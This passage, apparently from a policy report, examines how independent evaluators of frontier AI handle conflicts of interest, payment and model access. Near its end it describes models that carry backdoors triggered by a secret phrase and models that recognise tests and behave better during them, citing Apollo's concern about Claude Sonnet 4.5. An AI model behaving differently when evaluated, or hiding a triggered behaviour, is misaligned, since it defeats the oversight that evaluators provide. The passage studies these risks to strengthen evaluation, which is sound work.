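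Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, has a more mechanical rule. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. Apollo charges a market price for its work but takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

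Apollo's rule is easier to apply, since a person either owns shares or doesn't. But the published version omits friendships, and a hoped-for job might not count as a financial interest. METR's test covers both, but it relies on METR's own staff to imagine what an outsider would think, and people tend to be generous when they imagine how others will see their colleagues. METR could ask real outsiders instead. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. Gyges is one of METR's harshest critics, but the suggestion is practical and would probably cost little compared with the trust at stake.

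### Past and future employers

Bak-Coleman's most convincing criticism is that the word "simultaneously" makes AEF-1's question about employment too narrow. An evaluator can truthfully answer no even if she left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract there, or has a pending job offer from it.

Bak-Coleman contrasts this with medical and scientific publishing, where look-back periods are standard. The journal PNAS treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred within the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman says that every conflict policy he has read has a look-back period. He also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the existing literature on conflicts of interest, whereas the policy many medical journals share takes about a page.

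Bak-Coleman gives three examples of people whose ties were missed because of this gap. One worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bak-Coleman, this evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR recorded "No" under simultaneous employment, which was literally correct.

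Another example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI and joined METR. Bak-Coleman's source for the move is a September 2025 post by Cunningham. Eight months later, METR credited him in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent job at OpenAI. A further example is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its published safety document for GPT-4o, and he later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behavior on mental health.

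The job talks are the most worrying of these cases, because the evaluator had something to lose during the work. Bak-Coleman does not say what part this person played, and on a large team it may have been small. Even so, disclosure seems too weak a remedy when the evaluator could have been recused or the talks delayed until METR had published. A cooling-off period, during which evaluators may not join a company they have just assessed, would deal with the problem in advance.

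A former employee is harder to classify. Cunningham might go easy on old colleagues or be unusually hard on them, and he probably knows better than most outsiders where to look for problems. If he no longer holds any OpenAI shares, disclosing his previous job in the report would probably be enough. If he does, he should sell them or stay out of any assessment of the company.

In METR's defense, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is a section of METR's own report on its process. METR disclosed the conflict even though no question on the checklist required it. The general wording of section 2.4, about "potential conflicts of interest", arguably did require it, so the standard may have worked better here than its checklist. Because critics can use what an evaluator discloses, one that discloses nothing can appear to have fewer conflicts than METR.

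This defense does not cover every case. Hewitt's consulting and Cunningham's former job were public, but on personal websites. To find out which contributors to the *Frontier Risk Report* had recently worked at OpenAI, a reader would have had to look up each of them.

Evaluators can also argue that few people know how to test frontier models, and that many of them learned at the companies. Miles Brundage, who founded the institute Averi to set standards for AI audits, is a former policy chief of OpenAI, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. If, in December 2026, the Forum barred everyone who had worked at a frontier company in the previous four years, it would exclude nearly everyone with direct experience of how these companies have trained and tested their chatbots,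 since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

PNAS asks authors to disclose recent ties but does not bar those who have them. Although the shortage of experts is a good argument against a four-year ban, it doesn't count against a four-year disclosure rule, which would require only a few sentences from each evaluator. The Forum could close most of this gap by changing one question to cover employment, consulting and job talks over the previous four years.

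### Judging one's own work

Hewitt's case also raises the problem of self-review. Someone who helped a developer assess a model's risks may be reluctant to find later that the assessment missed something. The overlap looks modest here because he advised on persuasion and the later report dealt with mental health. A stricter commissioner might still have someone else handle any finding about persuasion.

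METR worked out an early approach by which AI developers would strengthen their safeguards as tests showed their models becoming more capable, and it says that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. METR can probably check fairly whether a company is following such a policy. It is less well placed to judge whether these policies are adequate, since finding them inadequate would count against its own idea. Someone who had no part in designing them should make that judgment.

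Some self-review can be acceptable if an independent party checks it, as SR 11-7 allowed at banks. The same arrangement could work for AI systems if the report made clear which parts the system's designers had checked.

### Competitors

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars only the developer being assessed from controlling the evaluator, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the other way around, without breaching it. Bak-Coleman points out that the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake the competitor held, but that the standard does not expressly bar the arrangement.

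Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced the company as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire. The case therefore shows a possible conflict of interest but no actual breach.

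If Anthropic still has a stake in Goodfire, Goodfire would have an incentive to be harsh, since Anthropic might gain from a damaging report on OpenAI. OpenAI knew or could easily have learned about the investment and chose Goodfire anyway, so it was presumably not very worried about this. Readers should worry less about harshness than leniency, because the company under review will usually dispute unfair criticism but hardly ever unfair praise. The greater danger may be that one company's confidential information reaches its rival, which would make companies more reluctant to give any evaluator deep access.

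The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap. If frontier companies may not own or govern an evaluator, a competitor may not control it either. But the signatories do not say whether holding 3% of an evaluator's shares counts as owning it, which a percentage limit would settle.

Medical guideline panels have a more graduated rule. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panelist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. According to Bak-Coleman, a panelist with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could copy this by letting a specialist with ties to a competitor help design the tests and having colleagues without such ties decide what the results mean.

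### Family and friends

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gap in AEF-1's checklist on family ties with a story about a brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an organization that evaluates the company. While he is evaluating it, she offers him a job at the company for four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts, although the general duty to disclose would still apply.

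Conflict-of-interest rules in other fields can miss siblings too. *IRB Member, Consultant, Staff and Guest Conflict of Interest Identification and Management* is the University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy for the board that reviews its medical research. It treats a financial interest of any value as a conflict and counts the interests of a member's spouse, parents and dependents. Its specific rules don't cover shares owned by a sister who supports herself, though members must also identify any other interest that might be a conflict. A list of relatives works best as a minimum, followed by a general question about anyone else whose welfare matters to the evaluator.

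The medical center does not require members to tell the board the specifics of a conflict. The same rule could suit evaluators who are reluctant to publish details of their marriages and friendships. They have little need to explain a conflict if they step aside from the review, but if they stay on it, they should give readers enough detail to judge the tie.

METR has disclosed in general terms that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this statement, argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. That is a fair description of what auditors' rules demand, and AI evaluation is far from meeting them. METR's statement covers its staff as a whole, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone with a close friend at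 Anthropic worked on a particular assessment of Anthropic. METR could disclose this for each report without naming the friends.

### Donors and effective altruism

The most heated dispute is about money from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the movement's donors have paid for a large part of AI safety research.

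Bak-Coleman mapped the connections among AI companies, these charities and the Forum's members. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. One example is Page Hedley, who leads the organization Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a charity in the movement. Bak-Coleman also notes exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. He used AI extensively to build the map and asked readers to report errors, so individual links need checking.

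Gyges traces the ties between METR and Anthropic in more detail. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the research center that METR split off from. Gyges writes that METR appears to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof.

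METR addresses concerns about its funding through its donation policy. It says that it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them, and that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. Its published donors range from Longview's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute.

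This answers part of the criticism. METR would probably survive if one of these donors left, and an evaluator with many donors can risk annoying any one of them. But the list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR depends heavily on a few of the donors. The stated ban covers employees of AI companies but doesn't mention investors, who may have far more money at stake. If METR published the size of each large grant and whether the donor has a significant holding in a frontier company, readers could judge its independence.

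It is also unclear how the donors' interests would affect an evaluator's findings. People who fear an AI catastrophe might welcome alarming findings, while investors in Anthropic would prefer findings that don't hurt the company, and Gyges says Coefficient Giving's main funders belong to both groups. The most likely distortion may be that an evaluator treats Anthropic more gently than its rivals, but neither critic presents evidence that this has happened.

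METR's published work gives some evidence about how independently it acts. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic then planned revisions, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, telling readers to rely on the original. An evaluator under Anthropic's influence would more likely have published only the gentler version. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low, so the review did not test whether METR would publicly contradict Anthropic on a conclusion that mattered more to the company.

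Bak-Coleman would not regard good conduct as a full answer. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, but he objects to the structure and to how it looks to the public. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with a similar place in the network funded their inspectors. This is a strong argument about public trust but a weaker one about accuracy, because an evaluator can look compromised and still be right, and an evaluator with no ties may not know enough to find anything.

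The network could also do harm even if no donor asks for anything. People who share training, friends and funders tend to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Suppose two evaluators each miss a certain fault one time in five. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only one time in 25. But if they always miss it together, because neither thought to test for it, adding the second evaluator doesn't reduce the one-in-five chance of missing it.

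Disclosure and recusal cannot fix this, because nobody involved has a conflict of interest in the usual sense. The AI Evaluator Forum itself asks companies to embed several organizations with different viewpoints and to let them say where they disagree. A company that already works with METR would therefore gain more from adding an evaluator with different donors and a different professional background than from adding another group in the same network, even if the new evaluator needed a few months to learn how frontier models work.

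## Choosing and paying the validator

A validator who has no shares in a developer, job offer from it or friends there may still want to please it, because the developer often decides whether she gets more work. In a client-pays arrangement, the party under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Financial audits, credit ratings and many food safety and pollution checks work this way, as do some evaluations of AI systems.

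### A model of the client-pays problem

Suppose a validator has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. A critical report lowers her chance of being rehired by some amount, d. If the client's future work is worth V to her, honesty costs her d × V on average. If she hides the fault, there is a chance, q, that someone will later discover that the pass was false. Discovery would cost her an amount L, which might include fines, lawsuits and other clients who leave. If she cares only about money, she reports the fault when

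q × L > d × V.

Suppose the future work is worth $1.5 million and a critical report cuts her chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%, so that d is 0.4. Honesty then costs her an expected $600,000. If the chance of discovery is 5%, L must exceed $12 million, eight times the value of the future work, for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

Few small evaluators have $12 million to lose. If this one would go bankrupt after losing $5 million, a larger fine would not deter it any further, and honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of discovery were above 12%.

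The table shows how large the loss from discovery must be for other values, with future work still worth $1.5 million.

| Chance of discovery (q) | d = 0.4 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 million | $3 million | $300,000 |
| 20% | $3 million | $750,000 | $75,000 |
| 50% | $1.2 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |

Random assignment lowers d. If an outside body draws the validator's name for each job, a critical report hardly affects her chance of getting the next one. The developer might still lobby that body or offer her other business, so d may stay slightly above zero.

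The inequality leaves out the cost of testing. A validator who intends to pass the model can skip the tests, and if proper tests cost $200,000, she saves that too. With a 5% chance of discovery, L would have to exceed $4 million even if d were zero. Random assignment therefore needs both a fee that covers the tests and some check that the validator ran them.

Most validators also care about the truth, so the model exaggerates how many would lie. But when clients pay for validation, the market can be corrupted even if no validator changes her behavior. Clients drop the validators who report faults and keep the ones who don't, and after a few years the lenient ones have most of the work.

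### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas comes from factory pollution in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study,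 so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, with these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
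- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

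Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit, at three-quarters of it or more, for 73% of plants, while the back-checks found such readings at 19%. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%, but some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just under the limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

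Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the same firms were responding to different incentives. This difference could not arise just because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their extreme readings are capped.

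The dirtiest plants probably improved most because the regulator focused on the worst violations. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had never acted on them.

Random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks began at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy began a year later, and the pollution they reported jumped at that point. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so some other change that year might explain the jump.

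Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors were only paid more, they would keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors to clients would fail on its own if the fee did not cover the tests. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is theory rather than a measured result. The Gujarat results are therefore not evidence that paying AI evaluators centrally would work if developers still chose them.

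The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits tentatively estimated at $7,300. The researchers warn that two years may be too short for collusion between back-checkers and auditors to emerge. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of frontier AI surely does.

Back-checks would be harder for AI in some respects. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model and compare scores, but it cannot as easily check a judgment that a company could contain a model that tried to escape its control. If back-checks cover only scores, evaluators will have a reason to report them accurately but may still interpret them generously.

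### Credit ratings and reputation

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and a better rating lets them borrow more cheaply. Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers, a few years after its rival Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterward, its ratings rose to Moody's level, with the increase in bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

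Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies. Strobl and Xia (2011) found that ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team rated complex securities backed by pools of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

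Other evidence suggests that reputation restrains the bias. Covitz and Harrison (2003) reasoned that if an agency protected its best clients by delaying their downgrades, bond prices would fall well before the downgrades came. They did not find this pattern at Moody's or Standard & Poor's, and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations than about protecting those clients. Some evidence indicates that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

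These findings are compatible if V differs between markets. An agency that rates thousands of ordinary companies risks little revenue by annoying any one of them. But a few investment banks arranged many of the complex mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008, and losing one of those banks as a client would have cost an agency far more. Frontier AI resembles the mortgage securities market because only a handful of companies build the models that evaluators most want to test.

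After the mortgage losses began, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee until it sees a rating it likes, but the issuer still chooses which agency rates its next bond.

### How evaluators of frontier AI get paid

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free or subsidized use of its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI also says that no payment depends on the results. This protects an assessor's fee this year, much as upfront payment did for ratings, but OpenAI still chooses whom to hire next year.

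Some nonprofits charge on principle. Apollo Research asks for a market price. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, writes in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services "to avoid subsidizing private actors", though it gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. The subsidy is a reasonable objection to free evaluations, since donors to a free evaluator in effect pay part of the safety budgets of some very rich companies.

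Other evaluators refuse fees. METR accepts free computing power from AI companies but no money, and Averi audited Google DeepMind without pay. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Averi's policy is to refuse cash from frontier companies and their executives.

Transluce has done no paid evaluations so far but may do so if it discloses them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Anthropic cannot cancel its employees' gifts, so they are less dangerous than a contract of the same size. Still, a harsh report on Anthropic might offend people who supply nearly a third of Transluce's revenue. METR's ban on such donations seems safer, but Transluce's percentages let readers see how much it depends on them.

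### Access as payment

Free use of a model can be worth a lot of money. A security report by METR (2026) describes how attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because it was not paying for the credits, so its spending had no natural limit.

Donors could pay for this kind of access instead. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, lists the large gifts it has received in *Funders*, including $600,000 for computing from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. But donors cannot buy evaluators access to models that developers have not released.

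METR depends on developers for much of its best-known work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several companies also give METR free access for research even when it is not evaluating anything for them.

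An evaluator's other income may depend on this access, because donors prefer to fund groups that can see the newest models and researchers prefer to work for them. Suppose one developer has never paid an evaluator anything, but donors would give the evaluator $2 million a year less if that developer denied it access. Over three years, the developer's goodwill is worth $6 million to the evaluator, four times the value of the future work in the earlier example.

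Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this problem. In his story about a brother who evaluates his sister's AI company, the brother also fears that he will never be invited back if his report isn't glowing. Banning payments that depend on findings doesn't remove that fear, because the next invitation isn't part of any contract. He can feel this pressure even if the developer doesn't threaten him or intend to influence him.

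The best evidence that a validator can criticize a developer without losing access comes from METR, which criticized Anthropic's risk report in May 2026. Anthropic still worked with METR on an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that appeared in September, and then gave METR internal data for its October study of the company.

This example involves one company and one fairly mild criticism. METR is also the best-known evaluator in the field, so dropping it after a critical report would have looked terrible. But a developer could stop answering emails from a new group with four employees without anyone noticing.

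Developers could reduce the problem by promising evaluators several years of access at a time, which could end early only for a security breach. They could also publish a list of the evaluators whose access they have ended or declined to renew. Both measures would cost little and would lower d for evaluators who take no money.

### Payment by developers

A major advantage of making developers pay is that they have the money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an evaluator who wanted to test whether a model could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about each flaw would have cost his team $50,000 to $100,000. When he raised this with a frontier company, it told him that the model could look for flaws on the open internet.

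Staff cost even more. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo thinks any missing role goes unaudited. Few charities could pay for such a team at every frontier company.

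The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, also sees money as an obstacle. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and calls for "sustainable funding models" so that more can. It also asks for independent judgment, but it describes a system in which developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the work goes. It does not say how assessors who depend on developers for business would stay independent. More money would ease the shortage of assessors, but it would also raise V.

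Accredited audit firms can make a stronger case for being paid by the client. A licensed firm with thousands of clients has a lot to lose from a scandal (L is large) and little to lose from one angry client (V is small). METR itself has a SOC 2 certification, a common security certification that organizations normally get by hiring an accounting firm.

The argument works less well for frontier AI. An accountant who approves false accounts has broken detailed rules, so others can later show that she was wrong. Krywko reports that no standard yet defines a rigorous AI audit. Without one, an evaluator can nearly always claim that her judgment was reasonable at the time, which keeps q low however valuable her license is.

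### Payment by users and insurers

A bank or hospital that buys a model suffers if it works badly, so it has a reason to want the truth about the model, as investors do about bonds. But a good report helps every user, including those who paid nothing. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $2 million and would be worth $10,000 to each of 500 hospitals. Together they would gain $5 million, but no single hospital would pay for the evaluation. Users also have little reason to pay for tests of dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

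Large customers could instead refuse to buy models that nobody outside the developer has evaluated, and insurers could refuse to cover those models. The Decoder's account of Averi raises both as possible ways to get audits without a government mandate. Insurers look especially promising because they lose money if they rely on an evaluation that wrongly passes a model, and they can spread the cost of an evaluation over many customers.

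An insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one. The insurer would have good reason to check whether a hospital's model misreads scans, and much less reason to check for a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed the policy's limit.

### Payment by donors

Donors let an evaluator work without a client, and METR says its donors enable it to follow the most promising research directions. A donor-funded evaluator can study a danger that no company wants to hear about, provided it can use public models or already has access to the models it needs.

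The main weakness is dependence on a few large donors. Coefficient Giving alone gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. Donors can also become a political liability. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement. A company that dislikes a report can point to these ties instead of responding to its findings, even if the ties never changed any of them.

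### Government institutes

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine settings, including nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and company accounts. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. The researchers recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, particularly those that examine the model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle security audits, governance audits and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

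A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, its staff can hold security clearances, and a law can require the developer to give them access. Its main weakness is that it hires and adapts slowly. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for this work, and AI companies would be competing for the same people. An institute may also answer to ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country. Their study describes who does the auditing in each setting but doesn't measure how well the auditing works, so its recommendation is based more on a plausible theory than on results.

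### A pooled fund and assignment by a regulator

With a pooled fund, all frontier companies would pay into one account, perhaps in proportion to what they spend on training models. The fund's managers would pay the evaluators, so no evaluator would bill the company she was judging. But the companies might control the fund and together cut off a harsh evaluator's funding. If each company still chose its own evaluator, evaluators would also still worry about whether they would be rehired.

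The most direct remedy is for a regulator to choose the validator. Stein and colleagues expect publicly appointed auditors to compete on quality for their next appointment, whereas auditors chosen by the client have a reason to compete on leniency. Assignment by a regulator, combined with a pooled fund and back-checks, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat.

LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Gujarat's audits were also mandatory, and auditors there still invented readings. If a law requires every developer to hire an auditor but lets each developer choose which one, it creates a large new market for lenient auditors.

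If the regulator assigns evaluators by public tender, the process is slow, and a model may be out of date before the regulator has picked someone. A random draw could send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model's hacking skills. To avoid this, the regulator would need to draw up a separate list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk in advance, and some lists might have only two or three names. A draw from such a short list would be close to a formality, and a developer could build relationships with everyone on it.

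Companies could try a version of this without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body draw an evaluator from each list, and promise in advance to give her the same access as one they had picked themselves. A company could still reject her, but only publicly and before it knew what she would find.

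## Setting the scope and the access it requires

Even a validator with no ties to the developer and a guaranteed fee can test only what she has access to. The access she needs depends on the claim she is testing, so she should decide on the claim before she negotiates access. If she starts from what the developer offers, she will probably end up testing whichever claims that access allows.

The bank's validator has only a login for submitting test applications. She cannot use it to confirm the vendor's accuracy table, because the vendor's test data may have overlapped with the training data. But the bank mainly needs to know whether the model predicts defaults among its own borrowers, and the login may be enough for that. She can submit old applications from the bank's files and compare the predictions with whether those borrowers defaulted.

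It also matters whether the claim is that a model can or cannot do something. One working piece of malware proves that a model can write malware, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly or a safety filter may have blocked answers it was able to give.

### From black-box to process access

With black-box access, a validator can only send inputs and see outputs. This access suits claims about averages, such as a claim that a recruitment tool gives men higher scores than women with similar résumés. It gives much weaker support to a claim that a model never does something. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators cannot efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, so their results depend on how they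 elicit answers from the model.

A developer can make black-box access far more useful without revealing the model's internals. It can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and let them switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. It can also show them the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If the released version refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an evaluator learns only that the safeguards worked that time. She can use the helpful-only version to find out whether the model can explain it, which matters if someone later gets around the safeguards.

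Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. It often includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who could only collect answers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If she could read the probabilities, she could estimate the risk from far fewer queries. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. She can use it to see what an attacker might get out of the model after training it not to refuse.

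With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect a model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and often retrain the model as she likes. She can look for internal signs of lying, or alter the activations to bring out hidden abilities. But finding nothing doesn't rule out either, because researchers can interpret only part of what goes on inside a large model. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model as of January 2026.

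Process access covers the developer's staff, documents, training records and internal test results. An evaluator needs it to check claims about the company, such as that it followed its own release procedure or disclosed all its test results, because the model's weights contain no evidence about either. Process access can't replace the other kinds of access, since even a complete set of meeting notes can't show how a model behaves.

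| Claim | Access it requires | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool scores two groups equally on average | Black-box, with many queries | The reason for any gap |
| A model can help someone write malware | Black-box | How often it would do so for ordinary users |
| A model could not help even if its safeguards failed | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning | Whether a better-funded attacker would get more out of it |
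| A model has no hidden objective | White-box, preferably with the training data | Whether the evaluator's tools would have found one |
| The company followed its release rules | Process access | Whether the records are complete |

### What a clean run of tests shows

Much outside testing is black-box, and the number of tests partly limits what it can show. Suppose a validator runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out any failure rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

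After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is therefore 0.1%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million uses, she would need 3 million clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Ten thousand wrong answers from a chatbot may be tolerable if they concern a shop's opening hours, but not if they concern the dose of a drug. A validator should therefore decide what failure rate would matter before she decides how many tests to run.

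The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 prompts consist of 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is 3%.

Estimating a failure rate from random tests assumes that the tests resemble real use, including use by people trying to make the model fail. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret phrase switches on. If the phrase appears in one random input in a million, 3,000 random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it. An attacker who knows the phrase can trigger the behavior every time, so an average failure rate is the wrong measure for such a fault.

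A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 tests measure its normal behavior. The bound then rises to 1%, or up to 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. Nobody knows what share of the tests a model has recognized, so a validator cannot just correct for it.

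Finally, the tested version may differ from the one people use, as it did for JPMorgan's reviewers. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably during the weeks of evaluation before its release. After release, the developer can still alter its instructions, filters or tools without changing the weights. A validator can guard against this by recording exactly which version she tested and repeating a sample of the tests on the released product.

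### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the code's drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties.

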